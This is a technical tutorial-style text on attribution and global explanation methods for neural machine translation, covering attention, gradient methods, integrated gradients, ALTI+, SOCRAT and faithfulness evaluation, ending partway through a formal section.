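# Per-example attribution and global explanation of neural machine translation models

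## Translation models, phrase tables and two kinds of explanation

A machine translation model translates text from one language into another. Given the German sentence *Die Kommission hat den Vorschlag angenommen*, a German–English model might produce *The Commission has adopted the proposal*. We can ask why the model translated *Vorschlag* as *proposal* in this sentence, or which English translations of *Vorschlag* it has learned for all the sentences in which the word might appear.

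A per-example attribution addresses the first question by scoring how much each input word contributed to one output of the model. A global explanation addresses the second with a description that should hold for the model's behaviour over all inputs, or over a stated population of them. For a translation model, this can be a bilingual word list. Even a perfect account of *proposal* in this sentence doesn't show whether the model would ever translate *Vorschlag* as *suggestion*, because the sentence didn't require that word.

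### How a neural model produces a translation

Neural machine translation (NMT) uses a single neural network for the whole task. The network produces the translation one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it reads the source sentence and the part of the translation it has already produced, which is the target prefix. If *x* is the source sentence and *y* a translation of *T* tokens, the probability that the model assigns to the translation is a product with one factor per token:

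$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The symbol $y_{<t}$ stands for the target prefix at step *t*. Each factor comes from a probability distribution over the model's entire vocabulary. At the last word of the example, the model has the German sentence and the prefix *The Commission has adopted the*. It might give *proposal* a probability of 0.7 and *motion* 0.1, with the remaining 0.2 spread over all other tokens (the figures are invented). The simplest way to generate a translation is to take the most probable token, add it to the prefix and repeat until the model produces an end-of-sentence token.

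The prefix complicates the first question. An English speaker who saw only *The Commission has adopted the* could make a fair guess at *proposal* without the German source, and a network can do the same. Voita notes in *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out* that older systems used the source and the prefix in separate models, whereas a neural network has to learn how to balance them. When it gets the balance wrong, it can produce fluent sentences unrelated to the source, which researchers call hallucinations.

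The classic NMT model has two halves. An encoder turns each source token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token and its surroundings. A decoder reads these vectors together with the prefix and computes the distribution for the next token. Attention connects the halves: at every step the decoder computes a weight for each source position and takes the weighted sum of what the encoder stored there, so while it produces *proposal* it may put most of the weight on *Vorschlag*. The Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, also uses attention within each half. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the computation as

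$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where each token contributes one row to *Q* (its query), one to *K* (its key) and one to *V* (its value), and *d* is the length of a query. The product compares every query with every key, the softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to one, and the output for a token is the sum of all the values under those weights. A Transformer runs many such units side by side. They are called attention heads, and a typical encoder has 48 of them by Voita's count.

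General large language models, which learn by predicting the next token in all kinds of text, can now also translate. At WMT 2025, the annual conference on machine translation, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, evaluated 60 systems, including 24 language models and online translation services that the organisers had added themselves. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, entered all 23 translation directions using only general-purpose language models. They asked the models for a translation in a plainly worded prompt, then repeatedly asked for a better one. Gowda, Gaido and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*, describe language models as strong general-purpose translation systems whose main drawback is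 cost.

Specialised translation models are still being developed. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reports that the team's largest translation model averages 88.5 out of 100 on general translation benchmarks, slightly above the 88.0 of Qwen3.8-Max, a much larger general model, when neither reasons before answering. GPT-6.1-Sol, which does reason first, averages 92.1.

The product formula also applies to language models, except that the source *x* becomes a prompt containing the instruction and the source sentence. Most of these models have no separate encoder, so they process the prompt and the target prefix as one sequence. Much of the research on explaining translation predates the shift to language models and describes encoder–decoder models, so we know its results hold for language models only where someone has checked.

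### The readable lexicon of statistical translation

Before NMT, statistical machine translation (SMT) was the leading approach, and its phrase-based form dominated for more than a decade (Ghader, 2020, *An Empirical Analysis of Phrase-based and Neural Machine Translation*). A phrase-based system splits the source sentence into phrases, translates each one and puts the results in order. A phrase is any run of words, whether or not it forms a grammatical unit. Haddow and Koehn (2011, *Phrase-based models*) give the example of *spass am* paired with *fun with the*, and report that restricting the system to grammatical phrases makes it worse.

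The system has three parts. A phrase table lists phrase pairs (runs of source and target words that translate each other) and their probabilities. A reordering model scores the order in which the system translates the source phrases. A language model scores how fluent the output is without using the source sentence.

Haddow and Koehn list translations of *den Vorschlag* learned from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. The table below shows the four most probable translations in their list.

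| German phrase | English phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| den Vorschlag | the proposal | 0.6227 |
| den Vorschlag | 's proposal | 0.1068 |
| den Vorschlag | a proposal | 0.0341 |
| den Vorschlag | the idea | 0.0250 |

These rows account for about 79% of the probability. Lower rows include *the suggestions* (0.0114), *the motion* (0.0091) and a bare *it* (0.0068), which the two authors attribute to noise. A single look-up therefore shows which translations an SMT system has learned for *Vorschlag*.

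Building such a table takes three steps. The first, word alignment, links the source and target words in a sentence pair that translate each other. A word may link to several words or to none. Automatic tools align millions of sentence pairs, and researchers evaluate the tools against links that human annotators drew.

Next, the system extracts every phrase pair that is consistent with the links, meaning that the pair contains at least one link and no word inside it links to a word outside it. Haddow and Koehn align *Michael assumes that he will stay in the house* with *Michael geht davon aus, dass er im Haus bleibt*. *Assumes* links to all of *geht davon aus*, and *that* links to *dass*, so the pair *assumes that* and *geht davon aus, dass* qualifies. The pair *assumes* and *geht* does not, because *assumes* also links to *davon* and *aus*. Finally, the system scores the pairs by relative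 frequency. The figure 0.6227 means that *the proposal* was the English side in about 62% of the extracted pairs whose German side was *den Vorschlag*.

The simplest reordering model penalises jumps by multiplying the score by $\alpha^{|d|}$ for each jump of distance *d*, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the opening example, the system translates *Die Kommission hat*, skips two words to translate *angenommen* (a jump of +2), then goes back over three words to translate *den Vorschlag* (a jump of −3). This word order therefore multiplies the score by $\alpha^5$. The language model, which uses counts of short word sequences from a large body of English text, has to offset this penalty by scoring *has adopted the proposal* higher than *has the proposal adopted*.

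To choose a translation *e*, the system looks for the highest value of the weighted product

$$\prod_{i=1}^{I} \phi(\bar f_i \mid \bar e_i)^{\lambda_\phi}\; d(\mathrm{start}_i - \mathrm{end}_{i-1} - 1)^{\lambda_d}\; \prod_{j=1}^{|e|} p_{LM}(e_j \mid e_{<j})^{\lambda_{LM}}$$

in which $\phi$ comes from the phrase table, *d* from the reordering model and $p_{LM}$ from the language model. The barred letters are the source and target phrases, and the exponents $\lambda$ set how much each part counts. Developers tune them on text that they have kept out of training.

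*Assessing the Bilingual Knowledge Learned by Neural Machine Translation Models* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) contrasts SMT, which represents its knowledge explicitly in separate statistical models, with NMT, which holds it implicitly in one large network. An NMT model has no phrase-table row for *den Vorschlag*. Whatever it has learned about the phrase is spread over weights that it also uses to translate other phrases.

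SMT is only partly transparent, however. A phrase table is typically larger than the corpus it came from, so people look up entries rather than read the whole table. The table lists possible translations but does not determine which one the system will output. In a particular sentence, the language model can cause *the idea* to rank above *the proposal*, and that choice needs a separate explanation because the phrase table alone does not show the reason for it.

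### One output or all of them, behaviour or internal parts

For an NMT model, an attribution for the token *y_t* gives one score to each source token and one to each token in the target prefix. In the version Voita describes, the scores add up to one. At the first step there is no prefix, so the source scores alone add up to one, and their total falls as the translation grows. There is some dispute about how to compute these scores.

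Surveys of the field call these explanations local. Atakishiyev and colleagues define a local explanation as a simple function that approximates the model in the neighbourhood of one input, which limits what can be concluded from it about inputs further away. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, see local and global explanations as continuous. In their view, one can work up from single cases to groups of cases and then to the whole model, and a global understanding also explains each single prediction.

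The second half of that view holds only for a complete global explanation. As the SMT example shows, a phrase table is a global explanation, but it does not by itself explain why the system chose a particular row for a given sentence. Whether the first half holds is an empirical question that depends on which cases go into the aggregate and what the scores for each case measure.

Explanations also differ in whether they concern the model's input–output behaviour or its internal parts, such as layers, neurons and attention heads. He and colleagues call these behaviour interpretability and model interpretability. Atakishiyev and colleagues merge this distinction with the first by equating global explanations of language models with mechanistic ones, which describe a model's inner workings. But the two distinctions are independent, so there are four combinations, and translation research has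 produced examples of each.

| | Input–output behaviour | Internal parts |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | Scores for how much each source and prefix token contributed to *proposal* | A map of the attention weights for one sentence |
| All inputs, or a stated population | A phrase table extracted from the outputs of an NMT model | The importance of each attention head, averaged over a dataset |

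Voita gives an example of an attention map from a model that translates English into Russian and also reads the preceding English sentence. To translate *it*, the model needs the grammatical gender of the Russian noun that the pronoun stands for. In one sentence pair, the map shows that the model draws on *heart* in the preceding sentence when processing *it*.

For the averaged head scores, Voita and colleagues traced predictions backwards through the network as far as the attention heads, rather than the input words, and averaged the scores over a dataset. Only a few heads mattered much. Some of these attend to neighbouring positions, some link verbs with their subjects or objects, and some pick out rare words. A variant of the technique that continues to the input yields the token scores in the top left cell. An explanation's cell depends on what its result concerns, which can be only inputs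 and outputs even when the computation runs through the inside of the network.

He and colleagues built the phrase table in the bottom left cell from the training examples that an NMT model predicts correctly. Such a table can list translations of *Vorschlag* without showing how the network computes them. A ranking of attention heads describes the network's inner workings but contains no translations.

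### Faithfulness and the usual measurements

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. Some papers call faithfulness fidelity. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose an attribution gives nearly all the credit for *proposal* to *Vorschlag*, but the network relied mostly on *adopted the*. The attribution is unfaithful, even though any bilingual reader will accept it and it agrees with the word alignment. Similarly, a phrase table extracted as a global explanation can read like a good dictionary but list pairs that the model does not use.

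Researchers cannot observe the reasoning process directly, so they test faithfulness by proxy, for example by deleting high-scoring words and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that these proxies rest on different assumptions, that their results can vary across tasks and models, and that validation remains an open problem.

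Forced decoding tests a model's predictions against a translation it did not produce. At each step, the researcher gives the model the reference translation up to that point and checks which token it predicts next. Suppose the prefix is *The Commission has* and the reference continues with *adopted*. If the model gives the highest probability to *accepted*, the researcher records a miss, then adds *adopted* to the prefix and checks the next token. Supplying the reference token allows each prediction to be compared with the reference at the same position, but the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, as it would in ordinary use. The method also counts acceptable synonyms as misses.

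Perplexity summarises the same exercise in one number, computed from the probabilities that the model gives to the reference tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every reference token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time.

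BLEU rates the translations that a model produces on its own, on a scale from 0 to 100. It measures how many short word sequences, usually of one to four words, a translation shares with a reference, with a deduction for output that is too short. It too penalises synonyms, and it is no longer the best automatic measure of quality. In the WMT 2026 results that the Tencent Hunyuan Team cites, a BLEU variant scores 0.725 on a combined measure of agreement with human judgement, against about 0.83 for the best language models used as judges. BLEU remains useful for comparing systems that differ in a single component, as when He et al. swap phrase tables in an otherwise fixed SMT system and read only the relative scores.

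## Scoring the input words behind one prediction

When the model in the running example produces *proposal*, an attribution method scores eleven words, six in the German source and five in the English prefix. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) write the common methods as one function, $\phi(w; y, c_t)$, where *y* is the output token, $c_t$ is the context at step *t* (the source sentence and the target prefix), and *w* is one word in that context. A higher value means *w* mattered more to the prediction, but each method measures this differently.

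### Attention, gradients and deleted words

The cheapest scores are the attention weights, which the model computes anyway:

$$\phi_{\text{attention}}(x_i; y, c_t) = \alpha(u'_t, h_i) \qquad\qquad \phi_{\text{attention}}(y_j; y, c_t) = \alpha(u_{t-1}, u_j)$$

The left formula scores a source word $x_i$, and the right formula scores a prefix word $y_j$. The attention weight is $\alpha$, $h_i$ is the encoder's vector for source position *i*, and $u_j$ is the decoder's vector for prefix position *j*. The decoder attends to the prefix first, which turns its state $u_{t-1}$ into $u'_t$, and then to the source. Older recurrent networks attend only to the source, so they give no scores for the prefix. A Transformer has many attention heads in several layers, and the researcher has to pick some or average them. The output token *y* does not appear on the right-hand side of either formula, so the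 weights are the same for *proposal* as for *motion* and cannot show why the model produced one rather than the other.

Gradient methods do depend on the output token. The network represents each input word by an embedding, a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how the output probability changes when each of those numbers moves slightly:

$$g(w,y) = \frac{\partial P(y \mid c_t)}{\partial w}$$

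This is again a list of numbers, and there are two common ways to reduce it to one score. The gradient norm adds up the absolute values. Gradient times embedding multiplies each value by the matching number in the embedding before adding:

$$\phi_{\text{norm}} = \lVert g(w,y) \rVert_1 \qquad\qquad \phi_{\text{grad}\times\text{emb}} = g(w,y)^{\top} w$$

If a word had the two-number embedding (0.5, −1) and the gradient were (0.4, 0.1), the L1 norm of the gradient would be 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and gradient times embedding would be 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The norm measures how sensitive the prediction is to the word. Gradient times embedding estimates how far the probability would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stays constant.

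Prediction difference measures that fall directly. It replaces the word's embedding with zeros, runs the model again and subtracts:

$$\phi_{\text{PD}}(w; y, c_t) = P(y \mid c_t) - P(y \mid c_t \setminus w)$$

The table below works through part of the example. All the probabilities are invented.

| Word set to zero | Probability of *proposal* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | |
| Vorschlag (source) | 0.15 | 0.55 |
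| Kommission (source) | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| angenommen (source) | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| hat (source) | 0.71 | −0.01 |
| adopted (prefix) | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Commission (prefix) | 0.69 | 0.01 |

*Vorschlag* has by far the highest score, and *hat* has a small negative score because the model is slightly more confident without it. *Angenommen* looks almost irrelevant only because the prefix already contains its translation. Deleting words one at a time misses their joint effects. Setting both *angenommen* and *adopted* to zero might lower the probability to 0.40, a fall of 0.30, whereas their separate scores add up to 0.20. The scores in the table also sum to 0.78, which is more than the probability they are supposed to explain.

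The method requires running the model again for every word. Zeroing a word also creates an input unlike anything in the training data, so part of the fall in probability may be caused by the unfamiliar input. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises this problem for perturbation methods in general. It adds that when gradient methods are applied to language models, noise can build up over the steps of generation.

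### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures the slope at the actual input, where the function can be flat even when the word is essential. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 its gradient is zero, so both gradient methods give *x* no credit, although moving *x* from 0 to 2 accounts for the whole output. The gradient could be similarly close to zero when a translation model is almost certain of *proposal*.

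Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input *x′* that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line to the real input *x*, collecting gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

*F* is the output probability, *i* indexes the numbers in the input, and $\alpha$ now marks the position along the line. In the toy function, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output. A word's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding.

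The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. If the probability of *proposal* is 0.70 for the real input and 0.01 for the baseline, the word scores add up to 0.69. Prediction difference offers no such guarantee. In practice a sum over *m* evenly spaced points replaces the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

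Between 20 and 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline of all-zero embeddings. The paper concedes that this isn't a valid input, but argues that it works because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings.

They also applied the method to Google's translation system of the time, a recurrent network, and found it so nonlinear that they needed 100 to 1,000 points. The English input was *good morning ladies and gentlemen* and the German output was *Guten Morgen Damen und Herren*. For the baseline, they zeroed every input token except the start and end markers. They then attributed the probability of each German token to the English tokens. *Morgen* got most of its score from *morning*, and *und* from *and*. They describe the attributions as aligning the two sentences and say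 the results make intuitive sense.

### Why a good word alignment is weak evidence

Attributions for a competent translation model should often look like a word alignment. To output *Morgen* rather than *Abend* (evening), for example, the model probably relies on the input word *morning*. Researchers could therefore test attributions against the human links that already existed for evaluating alignment tools. The alignment error rate measures how much the links derived from an attribution differ from the human ones, and lower is better.

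But agreement with human links measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Ferrando (2021), in *Major Breakthroughs in... Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation (IV)*, lists error rates on German–English of 36.4% for gradient times embedding and 21% for GIZA++, an alignment tool from the statistical machine translation era. GIZA++ uses only the sentence pairs, so its lower error rate cannot mean that its links explain what the neural model computed.

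Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, describe another way to improve the alignment without improving the explanation. One can read the attention weights at the step when the model produces a word, or one step later, when that word has become part of the prefix. The later reading gives a lower error rate, but because the prediction has already been made, the weights reveal much less about what caused it. The test also relies on human links that belong to the reference translation. If the model would have chosen *accepted* where the reference has *adopted*, there is no human link for the model's word.

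Conversely, an attribution can differ from the alignment and still be right. In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) asked whether such differences in attention were mistakes or desirable behaviour. As Li and colleagues point out, human annotators link some target words to no source word, so an alignment cannot be used to judge the scores for those words.

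Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested attention without reference to human links. They reasoned that if the weights on source words explain an output, contradictory weights should not produce it. In one sentence, their German–English model put most of its attention on *verfügbar* while producing *accessible*. When they moved the attention to *alle* (all), leaving none on *verfügbar*, the model still produced *accessible*.

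They repeated this for every word in the test translations, changing the weights at a single step each time so that later steps were unaffected. They shuffled the weights, made them all equal, or removed the largest one.

| Change to the attention weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 33% | 6% |
| All equal | 53% | 11% |
| Largest removed | 52% | 15% |
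| At least one of these | 68% | 21% |

The model still predicted the end-of-sentence marker in 94% of cases after its attention weights were altered. The weights can be altered in many other ways, so the true shares can only be higher. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention alone does not reliably explain a model's decisions.

That conclusion is fair for function words such as *the* and *of*. The evidence is more mixed for content words, since 79% of them were not preserved by any of the three changes, while keeping only the most attended source position preserved 83%. The test also records only whether the top word stays the same, so it could miss a fall in that word's probability from 0.9 to 0.4. The choice of *alle* may also be less contradictory than it appears, because the encoder reads the sentence in both directions and its vector for *alle* can carry information about *verfügbar*.

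### The words already translated

Function words have a high survival rate because a model can often predict them from the prefix. An attribution that scores only the source will still spread credit over the source words. For example, the last word of *Damen und Herren* is easy to guess from the first two, but the integrated gradients in the Google example could assign credit for it only to English words.

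Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied nearly the same phrase in the other direction. Their German–English Transformer translated a greeting to colleagues as *ladies and gentlemen*. They added small random noise to the source embeddings and measured how much the probability of each output word varied, then did the same for the prefix. *Gentlemen* depended heavily on the prefix, and in particular on *ladies*, according to the gradients. The first piece of the surname *Burtone* depended almost entirely on the source.

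Ferrando and Costa-jussà also examined attention in such cases. While predicting *gentlemen*, the model put most of its weight on the end marker or the final full stop of the German sentence. An alignment test counts this as a mistake, and such mistakes made up 60.6% of all errors in the best layer. But attention multiplies each weight by a value vector, and the value vectors for these closing tokens were close to zero. A large weight on one of them therefore means that the model takes almost nothing from the source, and the prefix determines the word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà consider attention well suited to explaining translation models, while Moradi and colleagues do not. The two findings are compatible if the weights are a poor guide to which source word mattered but a useful guide to how much the source mattered overall.

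To put the source and the prefix on one scale, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, developed a method called ALTI+. It relies on the fact that the output of an attention block at position *i*, $\tilde{x}_i$, is a sum of vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one for each input position *j*, plus a constant. The closer one of these vectors is to the total, the larger its contribution:

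$$c_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\big)}$$

The contributions within a layer add up to one. Multiplying them along each path through the network and summing over the paths gives each input word's share. Inside the decoder, ALTI+ measures both the source information that arrives through attention to the encoder and the prefix information that travels along a residual connection, which carries the decoder's own vector around the attention block.

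Ferrando and colleagues found that only 41% of the encoder's final vector at a given position came from the word at that position, or 47% in a larger multilingual model. The rest came from other words in the sentence. So even if an attention weight faithfully measures the influence of the vector at the position of *Vorschlag*, it doesn't measure the influence of the word *Vorschlag* alone. In translations from Spanish, their method also found dependencies between words in the English output, tracing *Williams* to *Mr.* and *for* to *thanks*. Scores that cover only the source words would have missed these.

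They then provoked hallucinations by inserting an unknown token into the prefix. They counted the resulting translation as a hallucination if its BLEU score was at most 3 and the normal translation scored at least 20. The source sentence's share dropped sharply in these cases. It was also noticeably lower for translations from English into Zulu and Xhosa than into French and Spanish. They suspect that the model is more likely to stop using the source when the prefix is in a language with little training data, but call for further research.

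ALTI+ stops at the decoder's last vector, before the model turns it into probabilities, so, like attention, it gives the same scores for every candidate word. It can show that the model relied on *Vorschlag*, but not whether *Vorschlag* favoured *proposal* over *motion*. Answering that question requires gradients or prediction difference.

### Rewriting the whole sentence

Zeroing embeddings and adding noise both require access to the network's input vectors. SOCRAT, the method introduced in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2017), requires only the ability to submit sentences and read the translations. It uses a separate network, a variational autoencoder, to produce variants of the source sentence that are meant to sound natural. For example, the autoencoder turned *Students said they looked forward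 to his class* into *Students said they looked around to his class* and *Some students said they really went to his class*.

The system under study translates about 100 such variants. For each word $y_j$ of the original translation, SOCRAT then fits a logistic regression that predicts whether the word appears in the new translation $\tilde{y}$:

$$P(y_j \in \tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}) = \sigma\big(\theta_j^{\top} \phi_x(\tilde{x})\big)$$

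Here $\phi_x(\tilde{x})$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which original source words remain in the variant $\tilde{x}$, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The coefficients $\theta_j$ are the scores. The last step groups source and target words that depend strongly on each other, allowing for uncertainty in the coefficients.

One SOCRAT experiment had a known right answer, which most attribution studies lack. The researchers took about 6,000 English–French pairs in which the French used the informal *tu* and added *However* to the start of the English. They then trained a model on these and a million pairs without *however*. Given *However, you might think this is good*, the model used *tu*, and SOCRAT showed that *tu* depended strongly on *However*. Without the adverb, the model switched to the formal register. In tests on Microsoft's commercial service, where the researchers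 had not planted a pattern, SOCRAT linked *doctor* to the masculine *ce* and *charming* to the feminine *danseuse*.

Some of the variants are unnatural. With stronger perturbation, the autoencoder produced strings like *Students said attended navigate to work as deep*. Because the system translates each variant from scratch, SOCRAT has no separate score for the prefix. If a source word changes an early output word, which in turn changes a later one, the source word gets credit for both changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola state that the scores describe the system only around the given sentence.

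### Attribution maps as hints for a second model

Researchers have also looked for ways to compare attribution methods without relying on human-made links. A test by Li and colleagues favoured prediction difference over attention. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) use a different test and reach a different ranking. They reason that if an attribution map captures how a translation depends on its source, another model should translate better when given the map as a hint.

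The maps come from a trained teacher model, and each has a row for every source token and a column for every target token. The student is an initially untrained Transformer that learns from 220,000 sentence pairs and a map for each pair. The experiment covers translation from German, French and Arabic into English. One teacher is Marian-MT, which has 74 million parameters and the same architecture as the student. The other is mBART, which has 610 million parameters.

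They compare eight methods, including attention, integrated gradients, gradient times embedding and saliency, which is the size of the gradient. DeepLIFT traces the difference between the real input and a reference input back through the layers. GradientSHAP averages gradients over noisy inputs and randomly chosen baselines. Layer gradient times activation applies the gradient-times-embedding formula to a hidden layer, here the last one of the encoder, with $h_j$ as the activation of unit *j*:

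$$\phi_j = h_j \,\frac{\partial P(y \mid c_t)}{\partial h_j}$$

Value zeroing is a deletion method inside the network. It sets the value vector of token *j* to zero, leaves the attention weights as they are, and measures how far the resulting vector at position *i* turns away from the original:

$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\ \tilde{x}_i\big)$$

The researchers rescale each column of a map to the range 0 to 1, then combine the rescaled map *E′* with the student's attention scores, $A = QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d}$, before the softmax. They try four operators: addition ($A + E'$), elementwise multiplication ($A \odot E'$), averaging ($\tfrac{1}{2}(A + E')$) and replacement of *A* by *E′*. The table gives the BLEU gains over a student without maps when they multiply the scores in the student's encoder by maps from Marian-MT.

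| Method | German–English (baseline 25.8) | French–English (baseline 27.0) | Arabic–English (baseline 40.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | +20.0 | +28.8 | +25.6 |
| Value zeroing | +19.9 | +27.1 | +27.9 |
| Layer gradient × activation | +11.8 | +15.1 | +16.7 |
| Integrated gradients | +9.6 | +13.1 | +13.4 |
| DeepLIFT | +8.3 | +10.7 | +13.4 |
| Saliency | +8.0 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| Gradient × embedding | +7.9 | +10.6 | +13.2 |
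| GradientSHAP | +3.3 | +6.5 | +7.3 |

Multiplication always worked best, and averaging was almost always worst. For value zeroing on German–English, the student scored 45.8 with multiplication, 41.9 with replacement, 41.8 with addition and 40.2 with averaging. Applying the maps to only half of the attention heads made little difference.

With mBART as the teacher, value zeroing gave the largest gains in all three language pairs (25.3, 35.9 and 33.7). Attention came second under multiplication, but with the other three operators, attention maps made the German–English student slightly worse than having no maps. The researchers trace this to mBART's tendency to put high attention on the last source token.

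Inserting the maps into the student's decoder-to-encoder attention rarely helped, although that seems the more natural place for them. The largest gain was 4.7 points, and replacing the Arabic–English scores with attention maps lowered the result by 27.1 points. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that once the student's translation departs from the reference, the columns of the map no longer match the words the student is producing.

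Despite the large gains, a score of 45.8 does not measure translation quality, because the maps give the student information about the reference translation. The teacher computes each map from the source and the reference together, and the student gets such a map even at test time. The map can reveal the order in which the reference translates the source words, and which source words belong to each target token. The method therefore could not be used on a new sentence without a known translation. The researchers call this an oracle setting and use the BLEU scores only to rank the maps.

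The controls show that the maps need meaningful content. Random maps lowered the scores by 2 to 3 points, and nearly diagonal ones by 3 to 4. But neither control contains information about which source word a target token translates, so neither separates a faithful map from one that only reveals the alignment.

A second version of the experiment comes closer to measuring faithfulness by having the student reproduce the teacher's own translation, using maps computed for that translation. The best scores were 75.4, 83.0 and 82.8, against baselines of 54.6, 53.4 and 59.5, and the ranking stayed roughly the same. However, the maps still depend on the text that the student has to produce, so a map could be very helpful for guessing the teacher's output without reflecting how the teacher arrived at it.

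The test may also favour certain methods. The student uses the maps inside its attention, which may suit maps that came from attention. The researchers trained another Transformer to reconstruct the maps from the sentence pairs, and the better it recovered a method's top three source tokens, the more that method helped the student (correlations of 0.88 to 0.97). The researchers also took most gradient scores from the first layer and reduced each token's gradients to a single magnitude. This discards the signs, so the integrated gradients in this comparison no longer have the completeness property. Layer gradient times activation would be identical to gradient times embedding at the first layer, so its lead over that method comes from the choice of layer.

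For these teachers and this way of using the maps, the ranking is evidence that attention, value zeroing and layer gradient times activation carry more usable information about a given translation than the other gradient methods do. It doesn't establish that these three methods are more faithful.

### Questions about one output

Attribution scores are most useful for checking a specific doubt about a specific translation. If the translation looks like a hallucination, the source share from ALTI+ can indicate whether the model ignored the source. If the model wrongly wrote *motion* instead of *proposal*, a user can run prediction difference for both words to find what favoured *motion*. SOCRAT is an option for commercial services that reveal only their translations.

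The scores are best treated as a hypothesis to test. In the *However* experiment, they suggested that *However* triggered *tu*, and translating the sentence once more without that word confirmed it. Finding out how often this happens in other sentences would require many more translations.

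## What theory says an attribution can imply

Those extra translations would still be needed with a more accurate attribution method. Suppose two English–German models both translate *My bank closed the account* as *Meine Bank hat das Konto geschlossen*. Model A has also learned to translate *bank* as *Ufer* when it means the edge of a river, while Model B has learned only *Bank*. The table gives invented probabilities that each model assigns to *Bank* when it has to produce the noun.

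| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| My bank closed the account | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The same sentence without *bank* | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The same sentence without *account* | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The same sentence without *closed* | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The bank of the river was muddy | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Prediction difference uses only the first four rows, so it gives both models the same scores: 0.70 for *bank*, 0.15 for *account* and 0.02 for *closed*. The scores are correct for both models. The models differ only in the last row, which the method never computes.

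Other methods have the same limitation, because none of them involves *river*. Gradients depend on inputs very close to the sentence, and integrated gradients depend on inputs along the line between the sentence and the baseline. Attention weights and ALTI+ depend on what the network computes for this one sentence.

Two real models would probably differ a little on the account sentence as well. Model A has to choose between two nouns, so it might rely more on *account*. But someone with only one of the models cannot compare its scores with the other's. A high score for *account* could also come from a model that has merely learned that *Bank* and *Konto* tend to occur together.

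### How much one explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this intuition into a definition. They start with a set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model might be, given what we already know about it. Seeing the model's output for an input $x_0$ narrows the set to the functions that give the same output there. Seeing the explanation as well narrows it further:

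$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}$$

Here *f* is the actual model and *E* the explanation. In the *bank* example, models A and B both belong to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$.

An explanation can rule out a few functions and still leave the model's behaviour elsewhere completely open. Günther and colleagues therefore measure how flexible each set is, using its Rademacher complexity. Draw *n* random inputs, give each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and see how well the best function in the set can match the labels:

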